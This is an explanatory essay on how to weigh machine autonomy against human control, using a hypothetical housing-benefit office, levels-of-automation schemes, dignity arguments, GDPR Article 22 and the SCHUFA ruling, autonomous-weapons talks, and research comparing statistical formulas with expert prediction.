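# How to Judge Growing Machine Autonomy Against Human Control

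## What machine autonomy and human control mean

Machine autonomy is the degree to which a machine selects and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Human control is people's ability to determine what a system does by designing it, setting its rules, operating it or withdrawing it. In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers began to study how the two relate, as computers took over some of the work of running aircraft, industrial plants and undersea vehicles. The same question now arises in welfare offices, hospitals, workplaces, road traffic and war. Philosophers, lawyers and social scientists now study it too, and researchers in different fields often use the same words to mean different things.

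In a hypothetical municipal office that pays housing benefit, caseworkers read claims in the order they arrive and grant or refuse each one. Then the office buys software that sorts claims into a fast queue for those that look simple and a slow queue for those that look doubtful. A year later, the software also recommends a decision, which a caseworker confirms or changes. Finally, the office lets the software send out grants and refusals by itself, and caseworkers see a claim only when somebody complains.

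When the software only sorts claims, caseworkers still make every decision, but a tenant whose claim lands in the slow queue may wait two months for her rent money even though nobody has decided anything against her. When the software recommends a decision, the caseworker still signs it, but she starts from the software's answer. If the office allows her four minutes per file, she controls only what she can check in that time. When the software decides (here meaning only that its output takes effect with no further human act), no one in the office determines the outcome of a particular claim. People still determine a good deal, since somebody chose the data and set the threshold for refusal, a legislature wrote the conditions of entitlement, and a manager can switch the software off.

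A machine can gain autonomy without any technical progress. The same program may go from recommending to deciding only because an office changes its rule about how the program's score is used. The program still computes the same score from the same records.

### Automation, machine autonomy and self-government

Automation is the use of a machine to carry out a task that a person did or could do. At a forum recorded in the National Academies' *The Ethics of Automation*, Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, gave a similar definition and treated an autonomous system as simply a highly automated one. His example was an Austrian attack on Venice in 1849 with unmanned balloons that carried explosives. The example suggests a reason to distinguish automation from autonomy. The balloons automated the delivery of a bomb but had almost no machine autonomy. Nobody directed them after launch,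 but they drifted with the wind and selected nothing themselves.

*The age of machine autonomy?* by Thomas Christian Bächle reports a finer division common in engineering. An automatic system reacts to a simple threshold. An automated system follows detailed rules that people wrote in advance. An autonomous system finds patterns in data and adapts to situations that its makers did not work through step by step. In the benefit office, an automatic system would send a reminder letter on day thirty, an automated one would apply the official income table, and an autonomous one would be a model trained on past claims. The boundaries are not sharp, so it is safer to speak of degrees of autonomy. Staff can work out beforehand what the income table will yield for any claimant, but they often can't do this with the trained model, especially for unusual claims.

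Human autonomy is different from machine autonomy. The word "autonomy" joins the Greek for "self" and "law", and it first meant a state's right to make its own laws. Kant applied it to persons, holding that a rational being is autonomous because it is both the author of the law and subject to it. In *Normgiving Technology?*, the philosopher Bruno Gransche builds on this to argue that technical "autonomy" is a metaphor. On his account, a person can take her principles from upbringing and tradition, as most of us do, and still be autonomous, because she can accept a rule as binding on her or reject it. She can even hold that a rule is valid for everyone and still make an exception for herself in a particular case. No machine does this. Designers and users set its goals and its criteria of success, and if it revises those criteria by learning, it does so under further rules that also come from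 outside. A machine is therefore heteronomous, meaning that it is directed by the laws of others. Nobody would want to buy a car that was autonomous in the full sense, since it might prefer to stand and rev its engine rather than drive to Munich.

Gransche extends the argument to the word "decide". People choose between options that they already judge better or worse by their own standards. A route planner ranks options by a standard that someone has supplied, and it has no stake in the result. Defining an autonomous system as one that can decide therefore explains one metaphor with another. His extreme example is a 2002 paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory that attributed free will to autonomous systems. He considers the vocabulary too widespread to remove and does not ask engineers to give it up, but he wants readers to know which features of human decisions also apply to machines.

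Bächle is more critical of the comparison. He argues that if one side defines autonomy by free will and the other by performance without supervision, their definitions already settle the answer. He adds that people are not self-sufficient either, because they depend on language, law, technology and their own bodies to act freely at all. On his account, autonomy belongs to a relation between people and machines, not to either alone. The benefit software example supports his view, because the software's machine autonomy rose when the people around it changed a rule, even though the software stayed the same. The example does not refute Gransche's main point, though. Gransche accepts that all sorts of influences condition human choice and denies only that they fully determine it. One can accept that autonomy depends on relations and still hold that only the human in the relation can refuse a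 goal.

The metaphor argument establishes where a machine's goals come from, but not that people control them. Suppose the office trains its model on ten years of past decisions. The model will reproduce the habits of those years, including some that no minister would defend in public. Its criteria came from outside, as Gransche says, but nobody chose them, so people can seriously lack control over a heteronomous machine.

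For practical purposes Gransche recommends a layered account, which he takes from a report for the German research ministry by the Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research. Gransche, Shala and colleagues (2014), in *Wandel von Autonomie und Kontrolle durch neue Mensch-Technik-Interaktionen* ("Change in autonomy and control through new human-technology interactions"), distinguish three layers and pair each with a form of control:

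- Normative autonomy is the freedom to set, accept or reject purposes. Normative control asks what morality requires, permits or forbids.
- Strategic autonomy is the freedom to choose a way of reaching a given purpose. Strategic control keeps the process on course towards it, for instance through feedback.
- Operational autonomy is the freedom to choose and use particular means. Operational control corrects or stops the use of a means that does not serve.

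An autopilot that follows a preset route has operational autonomy, and one that also selects the route has strategic autonomy. The benefit office's purpose, that nobody should lose their home because of a temporary loss of income, belongs to the normative layer. Deciding which claims to check closely is strategic, and deciding which register to query for a missing payslip is operational. People can delegate strategic and operational decisions to machines but not the normative layer, since for Gransche it is the only layer at which "autonomy" is meant literally. "Machine autonomy" therefore refers to the strategic and operational layers and never implies that a machine sets its own ends.

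### Levels and functions

The best-known scale of automation comes from work on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Divers were reaching their depth limits and fully independent robots did not exist, so the practical option was to let a computer take over parts of the job under a person's supervision. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out ten ways to divide the work between person and computer. The left side of the table paraphrases them, and the right side applies them to a housing claim.

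| Level | Division of work | In the benefit office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to implement | The caseworker decides and the software prints the letter |
| 2 | The computer helps by determining the options | The software lists the awards that the rules allow |
| 3 | The computer also suggests an option, which the person need not follow | The software marks one award as its suggestion |
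| 4 | The computer selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | The software drafts a decision, and the caseworker issues it or leaves it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | The letter goes out when the caseworker clicks "approve" |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it | The letter goes out after two days unless the caseworker blocks it |
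| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did | The letter goes out at once, and the caseworker gets a daily list |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only on request | The caseworker can look up past decisions |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and reports when its program calls for a report | The caseworker hears only of cases that the software flags |
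| 10 | The computer also determines whether to do the job at all | The software reopens settled claims by itself and flags some of them |

Most of the public argument concerns the step from level 5 to level 6, where silence starts to count as consent. The steps from 7 to 10, which concern what people learn afterwards, get less attention. Staff who hear only about the cases their software flags cannot easily find out what it misses.

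The scale describes how one choice is made and carried out, so it fits the sorting stage in the benefit office badly, where the award stays at level 1 while the queue runs at level 7. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting the work into four functions that designers can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. For a housing claim, the software might fetch wage and tenancy records, estimate the chance that the claim contains an error, pick grant or refusal, and send the letter with the payment order. An office that only sorts claims has heavily automated the first two functions and left the decision to the caseworker. But a caseworker who reads a summary and a risk score instead of the file decides on the basis of what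 the software retrieved and how it weighed it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens stress that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it, and the caseworker's dependence on the summary is one such change.

Later schemes combine levels with functions in other ways. Gransche sensibly concludes from them that we should hesitate to call any whole system autonomous, because its parts differ in autonomy and may differ again from one phase of a task to the next. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises a more basic objection from David Kaber of North Carolina State University, that levels of automation do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. If an office works at level 5, we know that a caseworker clicks, but not whether she, her manager or the software's supplier should answer for a wrongful refusal.

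### In, on and out of the loop

A simpler vocabulary describes a person's role while the system runs. A person is in the loop if she must approve each action, and on the loop if she watches and can intervene. People are out of the loop if no one is involved while the system runs. Level 5 therefore puts a person in the loop, and level 6 puts her on it. From level 7 upwards, people are out of the loop for a particular decision because they learn of it only after it has taken effect, if at all. Ito described the names that operators of unmanned aircraft use for two of these arrangements. Under "management by consent", the system waits for approval. Under "management by exemption", it begins to act and the operator may override it.

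Bächle observes that people often still monitor systems labelled "out of the loop", so the label can hide a good deal of human presence. The label "on the loop" can also mislead, by overstating human control. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which operators had very high responsibility and very little to do. Such operators are on the loop by definition, but how much they can control depends on their time, their information and their authority to say no.

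### Where people hold control

All three loop terms refer to a system's operation, which is only one of four places where people hold control. Human oversight, in which a person monitors a system and can correct, override or stop it, also happens during operation. In the benefit office, the caseworker with the "approve" button provides this oversight.

Much of the outcome is fixed before the caseworker starts work. Engineers and the officials who commission them choose the software's data, its measure of success and the threshold at which a claim counts as doubtful. The office's rules determine which claims the software may decide, how many files a caseworker must clear in a day and whether she has to justify departing from the recommendation. Law and politics determine who is entitled to benefits, what reasons a refusal must contain, where a claimant can appeal and whether an authority may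 use such software at all.

Strong control in one place can partly make up for weak control in another. A court can overturn a whole class of refusals that no caseworker noticed, but it acts late and only when someone brings a case. A caseworker can help one tenant the same day but can't change the threshold. When the office's system moves from recommending decisions to making them, caseworkers lose control and the people who set the threshold gain some, perhaps without knowing it.

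### Why the whole arrangement has to be judged

A verdict on a program alone will be unreliable if the result depends as much on thresholds, workloads and rights of appeal. The verdict should cover the whole socio-technical system, which is the people, organisation, rules and machines that produce a result together. *Socio-Technical Approach*, by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, traces the idea to a study of coal mining that Eric Trist and Kenneth Bamforth published in 1951 for the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London. Under the older "hand-got" method, small groups with their own leaders had worked at the coal face. Their members knew each other well and knew the whole cycle of work. The mechanised longwall method replaced these groups with teams of forty to fifty men, and the new equipment broke up social ties that the work had depended on. Because machinery and organisation had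 changed together, it was hard to tell how much of the trouble came from each.

A later comparison by the same institute came closer to separating them. In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues studied two longwall faces in one seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and similar geology. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with one task and its own pay. On the "composite" face, 41 men formed a single team, shared one pay packet equally and arranged their own rotation of tasks and shifts. After allowing for differences in the seam and in haulage, the researchers estimated that the conventional face produced 78 per cent of its potential output and the composite face 95 per cent. Absence was 20.0 per cent of possible shifts on the conventional face and 8.2 per cent on the composite face.

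On the conventional face, cutters were paid by the yard and fillers by the ton, so neither lost anything by leaving a mess for the next shift. About a quarter of all working time there went on extra work that one group had made for another. The deputies, who were the first-line supervisors, spent their days dealing with breakdowns and administering a price list of 170 items. Deputies on the composite face had seven items to administer and more time for safety. The deputies on the conventional face were busier from hour to hour but had, if anything, less control over what happened underground.

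Trist and his co-authors admit that a comparison of one pair of faces can show the direction of the effect but hardly its size. They expected the best conventional faces to outperform the weaker composite ones. A second comparison, between two composite teams in the same pit, showed an effect in the same direction. The team that rotated more freely extracted two to three percentage points more of the available coal. This evidence is enough to refute the idea that a given machine has a fixed effect on work. The principle that followed, that designers must optimise the technical and social parts of a work system jointly, still guides current research. *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems* applies it to an autonomous mine. The principle also applies fairly easily to the benefit office, where managers who reward the software team for claims closed per day will leave the appeals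 clerks to deal with the resulting problems.

### What is at stake, and four views

Four values recur in disputes over such arrangements. Accountability requires that someone can explain a decision, answer for it and put it right. Dignity is each person's standing as someone to whom others owe reasons. Safety is protection from harm, including harm that tired or careless people cause and a machine might prevent. Human self-determination is people's ability, alone and together, to set the ends they live by. This is autonomy in Kant's sense and the normative layer of the Fraunhofer report.

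People who accept all four values still disagree about the benefit office. Some believe that certain decisions must stay with people however well a machine performs, and that refusing a family's rent money may be one of them. Others say that the better decider should decide, and they would first compare the software's errors with the caseworkers'. A middle position allows machines to act under meaningful human control, which means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and that its actions can be traced to people who understand their role. A fourth group argues that institutions rather than individual overseers must hold control, because many people and machines together produce each refusal. They would examine the audit, the appeal and the power to withdraw the software, rather than just the caseworker's button.

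## The view that some decisions must stay with people

Suppose the benefit office compares its software with its caseworkers for a year and finds that the software makes fewer mistakes, including fewer wrongful refusals, and treats similar claims more consistently. Some people would still object to letting it refuse a claim by itself. They hold that certain decisions wrong the person affected when a machine makes them, however accurate the machine is. A defendant can complain that the judge never listened to him even if the verdict was right, and on this view a family can make the same kind of complaint if no person decided their claim.

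The argument usually appeals to dignity. Its simplest form has two premises and a conclusion:

1. For some grave decisions, respect for a person requires that someone capable of grasping her worth consider her case.
2. A machine cannot grasp a person's worth.
3. People may therefore not delegate those decisions to a machine.

Neither premise is about accuracy, so more accurate software does not weaken the argument. The argument also does not depend on responsibility gaps, which are harms that someone should answer for although nobody meets the conditions for answering. Even if a legislature made the head of the benefit office liable for every wrongful refusal, the tenant could still say that nobody had considered her. If anyone wrongs her by withholding respect, it is the people who delegated the decision, because a machine owes nobody respect.

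The second premise is probably true of present systems. A language model can write a letter that mentions the tenant's sick daughter, but few people think that writing this amounts to caring what happens to her. Someone who defines understanding by performance alone will regard the question as open. Most of the dispute, though, concerns the first premise.

### Killing

Philosophers and lawyers have developed this argument most fully for weapons. The philosopher Peter Asaro gave it a legal basis in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. Asaro argues that these rules presuppose human judgement, as do the human rights to life and due process. From this he derives a duty not to authorize a machine to initiate lethal force unless a person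 has determined, in each case, that the force is morally and legally legitimate.

Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that a human being should make any decision to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost. He said machines cannot do this because they lack morality and cannot die. Heyns accepted that autonomous weapons might one day comply with the law and even save lives on average. He thought it might still be wrong to let them decide whom to kill, and he called for national moratoria while states considered the question.

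The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, gave a more cautious version in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018). It argues that how a person dies matters as well as whether he dies, including how others decided to kill him. These concerns are most acute when the target is a person rather than an object such as a radar station.

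The ICRC has since proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) now defends the ban mainly on different grounds, which concern what such weapons would probably do. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police forces might use them and that states or armed groups might acquire and misuse them. These are strong reasons, but some depend on the state of the technology. If sensors could reliably recognise a person trying to surrender, part of the ICRC's case would weaken, but Asaro's and Heyns's arguments would be unaffected.

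### Judging, dismissing and refusing benefits

Unlike a killing, a refused housing claim can be reversed on appeal. Whether the argument for human consideration also applies to such decisions depends on why killing calls for it. If the reason is that death is final, the argument hardly extends beyond lethal force. But if the reason is that one party holds power over another who cannot escape it, the argument also covers courts, employers and benefit offices.

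The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, took the broader reading in its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018). It argued that human dignity limits how algorithms may classify people, especially people who do not know they are being classified. It also held that we must be able to know whether we are dealing with a person or a machine. Much of this restricts hiding the use of machines more than it restricts delegating decisions to them. The benefit office could meet the demand for openness by printing "software took this decision" on every letter, but the tenant would still have no person to consider her case.

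Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offer a more specific reason for courts in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be liable to judgment. A juror can imagine being on trial because she might be tried one day. Their argument excludes machines, even ones that predict reoffending better than any juror, because a machine will never be tried.

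This reasoning fits a criminal sentence well. A judge who sentences a thief sets the number of months and also condemns the theft on behalf of people who live under the same law. The reasoning fits some dismissals better than others. An employer who dismisses a worker for dishonesty passes judgement on her, and she can reasonably want a person to have weighed her side. When an employer closes a warehouse and selects redundancies by length of service, it is applying a rule, and it makes little difference to the workers whether a manager or a spreadsheet counts the years.

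Many benefit claims resemble the warehouse example. If the tenant earns well above the income limit, nobody has to judge her worth to refuse her, and she may prefer that nobody does. But suppose she reported a change in her income three weeks late because her daughter was in hospital, and the rules excuse lateness for "good reason". Someone then has to decide what people can fairly expect of a mother in that week, which is much closer to what a judge does. The extension therefore works for some decisions within each field but not others. A ban on all automated refusals would be too broad, while a ban limited to courts would miss cases like the late report.

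In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considers several grounds for such a right, including accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and the demand that the state treat people as individuals. He concludes that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. People also generalise from past cases and often cannot explain their judgements. Huq would usually favour a different right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, calibration means that predictions match outcomes, so if software assigns a 20 per cent risk of error to each of a hundred claims, about twenty of them contain an error. His argument is persuasive against a general right, but it has less force against a narrow right for decisions that condemn someone or depend on what counts as a good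 excuse. Calibration requires an outcome to check against, and no later event shows whether an excuse was good enough.

*Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) proposes firmer limits, with "categorical red lines" for cases in which a person's nominal consent cannot legitimise high-stakes automation. If a machine decision violates someone's dignity, it would be odd if ticking a consent box made it acceptable. But a person who would rather have software handle her claim than a prejudiced clerk also deserves respect, and a strict red line would override her choice.

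### Objections and replies

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist with serious concerns about autonomous weapons, advises their opponents to combine several kinds of objection and not to rely on dignity alone. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019) shows that writers use the word "dignity" in several senses. Sharkey accepts that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in some of these senses, but points out that other weapons and technologies do so too.

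Defenders can answer that courts do apply the concept of dignity. In 2006 the German Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The judges held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects in an operation to save others. So dignity has enough content to decide a hard case. But the case does little to support the first premise, because under that law the defence minister would have given the order. The minister could have agonised over every passenger and still violated their dignity. Human consideration is evidently not sufficient for respect, and the judgment leaves open whether it is necessary.

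A more awkward objection is that people often kill and refuse others without respect. An artillery crew that shells a wood knows nothing about the soldiers in it. A caseworker with four minutes per file may refuse the tenant without thinking of her as a person. The objection exposes an ambiguity in the first premise. If respect requires that someone actually consider the person's worth, the premise rules out a great many human decisions as well as those made by machines. If the decider only has to be capable of considering it, the inattentive caseworker meets the requirement, but the tenant gains very little from having a person decide.

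The best reply is that the capacity matters because it brings a duty. The caseworker has a duty to attend to the tenant and does wrong if she doesn't. The tenant can reproach her, and she may feel ashamed and reopen the file. A soldier can see that the man in his sights is unarmed and frightened, and hold his fire. When software takes over, nobody has the task of attending to this particular person, so nobody can fail at it. I think this reply shows that people lose something when they delegate. It does not show that the loss outweighs a large gain in accuracy, and a family that keeps its home because the software avoided a clerk's mistake has reason to care more about the home than about that loss.

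Robert Sparrow focuses on the message sent by delegating a decision rather than on who makes it. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he argues that even in war, people must maintain some relation to the enemy as fellow human beings, and that sending a machine to kill them can treat them like vermin. He grants that convention partly determines what counts as disrespect, as it does with the treatment of corpses. This makes the argument more plausible but less stable, because the insult might disappear if people came to regard autonomous weapons as no more insulting than cruise missiles. But states could strengthen the convention by writing it into a treaty.

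Other critics judge a decision by the reasons people receive and how they are treated, whether a person or a machine made it. A system that explains each refusal, invites the tenant to respond and corrects its mistakes within a day may treat her better than a caseworker who sends a form letter. Defenders reply that giving the tenant reasons also means being open to hers. If she has a reason that the form's designers didn't foresee, a person can recognise it as relevant, but the software may have no category for it.

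This reply is sound, but it supports different rights in different cases. The tenant can present her unforeseen reason on appeal, so she needs quick access to a person who can change the result, and enough money to live on in the meantime. A man cannot appeal after a drone has killed him, so anyone considering his reasons must do so before the weapon fires. The argument for a human decision in advance is therefore much stronger for killing than for benefits, even if the same idea of respect underlies both.

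### Whether people feel less respected

Researchers have tested how people respond to machine decisions, mostly by asking them to imagine one. In *Medical AI and human dignity*, Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) gave participants short healthcare scenarios that varied whether a human or an AI system decided, whether the outcome was good or bad, and whether the decision was a diagnosis or an allocation of scarce resources. Participants found the AI more dehumanising and consistently saw humans as appropriate decision-makers. For diagnoses, their sense of being treated with respect depended more on who decided, while for allocations, which are closer to a housing claim, it depended more on whether they got what they needed.

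Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022) found similarly mixed results in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, which covered six areas of personnel management. People generally felt that human decision-makers treated them with more respect. But on some measures they preferred a favourable decision from an AI system to an unfavourable one from a person.

Two other teams looked for the cause of the dislike. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, ran four laboratory experiments with 798 participants in total and a randomised experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation. Participants judged personnel decisions by an algorithm to be less fair than identical decisions by people, largely because they assumed the algorithm had ignored context and qualitative information. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, found that laypeople rated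 human judges as fairer than AI judges. Perceived accuracy and thoroughness explained much of the difference, which shrank when the AI judge offered a hearing and gave a decision people could understand.

These results suggest that much of the apparent demand for human recognition is a worry about careless decisions. But they cannot settle the moral claim. A charming official can make a claimant feel respected while cheating her, and a victim of discrimination may never learn that anyone wronged her. People who grow up with automated refusals may also stop minding them, even if the refusals are no more respectful than before. The evidence bears most directly on Sparrow's version, because surveys can measure what people currently take to be an insult. It also gives the benefit office a practical reason to take care, since feeling demeaned is itself a harm.

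### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Lawmakers have acted on this view for decades. A French statute of 1978 barred courts from basing decisions that assess a person's conduct on automated processing that profiles that person. The best-known provision today is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, as a refusal of housing benefit clearly does.

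Levitina (2024) explains in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that Article 22 of the GDPR takes the form of an individual right but works as a general prohibition, so nobody has to invoke it. An organisation may automate the decision only if a contract with the person makes this necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The person can then usually express her point of view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

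The GDPR's exceptions take it far from the pure dignity argument. Consent makes a solely automated decision lawful, and so can an act of parliament. In the permitted cases, a person has to review the decision only afterwards and on request, which is roughly what the argument about appeals supports for reversible decisions. Under the official guidelines that Levitina describes, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider information besides the machine's output. But Levitina objects that the GDPR sets no standard for the quality of the human decision itself, so an organisation can supply a reviewer who is unqualified, biased or too trusting of the software.

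The obvious way around Article 22 is to have software produce a score and a person announce the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this in its December 2023 SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. The agency described its method in general terms and withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

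The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe the woman no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

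The judgment concerned a score that one company passes to another, but its reasoning could also apply to the benefit office. If caseworkers confirm nearly every refusal that the software recommends, a court could well find that the recommendation was itself the decision, even though the office called it advice. In February 2025 the same Court strengthened the right to reasons in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a dispute over a mobile phone contract worth ten euros a month. It held that a person can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data.

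In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the provision. Its Digital Omnibus proposal would replace the right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which organisations may take solely automated decisions. The three exceptions would become those conditions, but a company could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have taken the decision, which would make "necessary" a much weaker test. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, and the rules described above are those of the text that the Court interpreted in SCHUFA.

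### The negotiations on autonomous weapons

No treaty yet deals specifically with autonomous weapons. States have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to states the following week, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

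The report contains elements for a possible instrument, including a definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems, prohibitions drawn from international humanitarian law, a requirement of human control and judgement, measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility. The group recommended that the November review conference endorse these elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. It did not recommend opening negotiations on a binding treaty.

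The definition depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose. In the United Nations transcript of the group's last day, the chair reads the definition as covering a weapon that chooses its own targets within a category, such as tanks, but not one that personnel send against a particular formation they have identified themselves. This distinction follows the concern in Asaro's argument quite closely, because it depends on whether a person or the machine chose the target.

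The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft, otherwise owes little to the dignity argument. In it, human judgement and control serve to ensure that attacks comply with international law. The draft would have had states limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation and the number of attacks. Its operative rules mentioned ethics only once, in the phrase "due regard for ethical considerations". According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the final report omits this reference and those to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The remaining reason for human control is a legal one, and a state could use it to argue against human control if it believed that its weapons followed the law more reliably than its soldiers.

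Russia came close to doing so. Its delegate told the United Nations meeting that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could have large advantages under humanitarian law. He accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Austria regretted the late deletions and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol, arguing that further discussion would settle nothing.

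Human Rights Watch reported that 76 states supported negotiations by then, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its parties. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed starting negotiations. Campaigners wanted a protocol within a year. In a joint appeal published by Human Rights Watch (2026), Nicole van Rooijen, the director of the coalition Stop Killer Robots, warned that the weapons could undermine human dignity and the protection of civilians.

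The review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), states agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about applying humanitarian law to autonomous weapons. According to A News, the group will then recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

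The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a protocol in 2028 just as they blocked negotiations in 2026. The UN General Assembly offers another route. In October, 163 states in its First Committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations. After the conference, A News reported an ICRC statement urging governments to find a way to act on the resolution.

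## The view that the better decider should decide

On this view, a task should go to whichever person or machine gets better results for the people affected. Under it, human control is worth keeping only while it produces good results. Russia's delegate applied the view to autonomous weapons, a field with little public evidence, when he claimed at the weapons talks that they could have large advantages under humanitarian law.

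Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse sixty of every thousand tenants who are entitled to housing benefit, and software would wrongly refuse forty. If caseworkers keep making the decision, twenty more tenants in every thousand go without rent money they are entitled to. People who hold this view think that anyone who favours keeping caseworkers in charge owes those tenants a justification. They still want people to set the goals, including who is entitled to benefit and what counts as a mistake.

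### Formulas against experts

The evidence begins with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), in which the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning information about a person into a prediction. In clinical judgement, an expert weighs the information in her head, while in statistical prediction a formula fitted to past cases weighs it, often by giving each fact points and adding them up. Meehl found up to twenty studies that compared the two, on questions such as who would complete a training course or return to prison. In all but one, the formula predicted about as well as the experts or better.

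By the time Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl wrote *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), there were nearly a hundred such comparisons, and almost all showed the same pattern. In one of their examples, 29 clinicians and trainees tried to use scores on a standard personality test to tell psychotic from neurotic patients. They were right 62 per cent of the time on average, and the best of them 67 per cent. A rule that added three of the scores and subtracted two others was right 70 per cent of the time.

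Dawes, Faust and Meehl explained that a formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time and ignores facts that don't predict the outcome. Clinicians' judgments vary from day to day, and many clinicians never learn how their patients fared. The three psychologists did allow for exceptions. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight because he goes every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should overrule it. In practice, experts tend to find too many such exceptions.

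*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine and psychology, found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and experts in 6 to 16 per cent. The experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person, which is evidence against the view that a face-to-face meeting must improve a prediction.

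Still, neither experts nor formulas clearly won in roughly half of these studies. In those cases, the view gives no reason to replace an expert, except that a formula is usually cheaper. Diagnostic rules in medicine have also done worse than the average suggests, rarely beating doctors' judgement in the few direct comparisons.

Even untrained people can sometimes predict as accurately as a formula. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment in which Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed 400 online participants short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS, a commercial risk score. When the experiment was repeated, people again did about as well as the formula under the original conditions, but they did worse than it when nobody told them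 after each answer whether they had been right. Judges seldom get such prompt feedback, so their working conditions are closer to those of the version without it.

### Deciders who disagree with each other

Experts also disagree with one another, so the outcome of a case can depend on who decides it. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported that Colombian asylum seekers in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success before one immigration judge and an 88 per cent chance before another in the same building. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which draws on half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges, proposes testing whether a decision can be predicted before the judge has heard the case. If it can, the hearing probably matters less than it should.

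If a decider's estimates miss the truth by a constant bias *b* plus a random error with standard deviation *s*, the average squared error is *b*² + *s*². When two caseworkers read the same file differently, their inconsistency adds to *s*. A fixed rule removes this part of *s* because it gives identical files the same estimate, but it may still have a large *b*.

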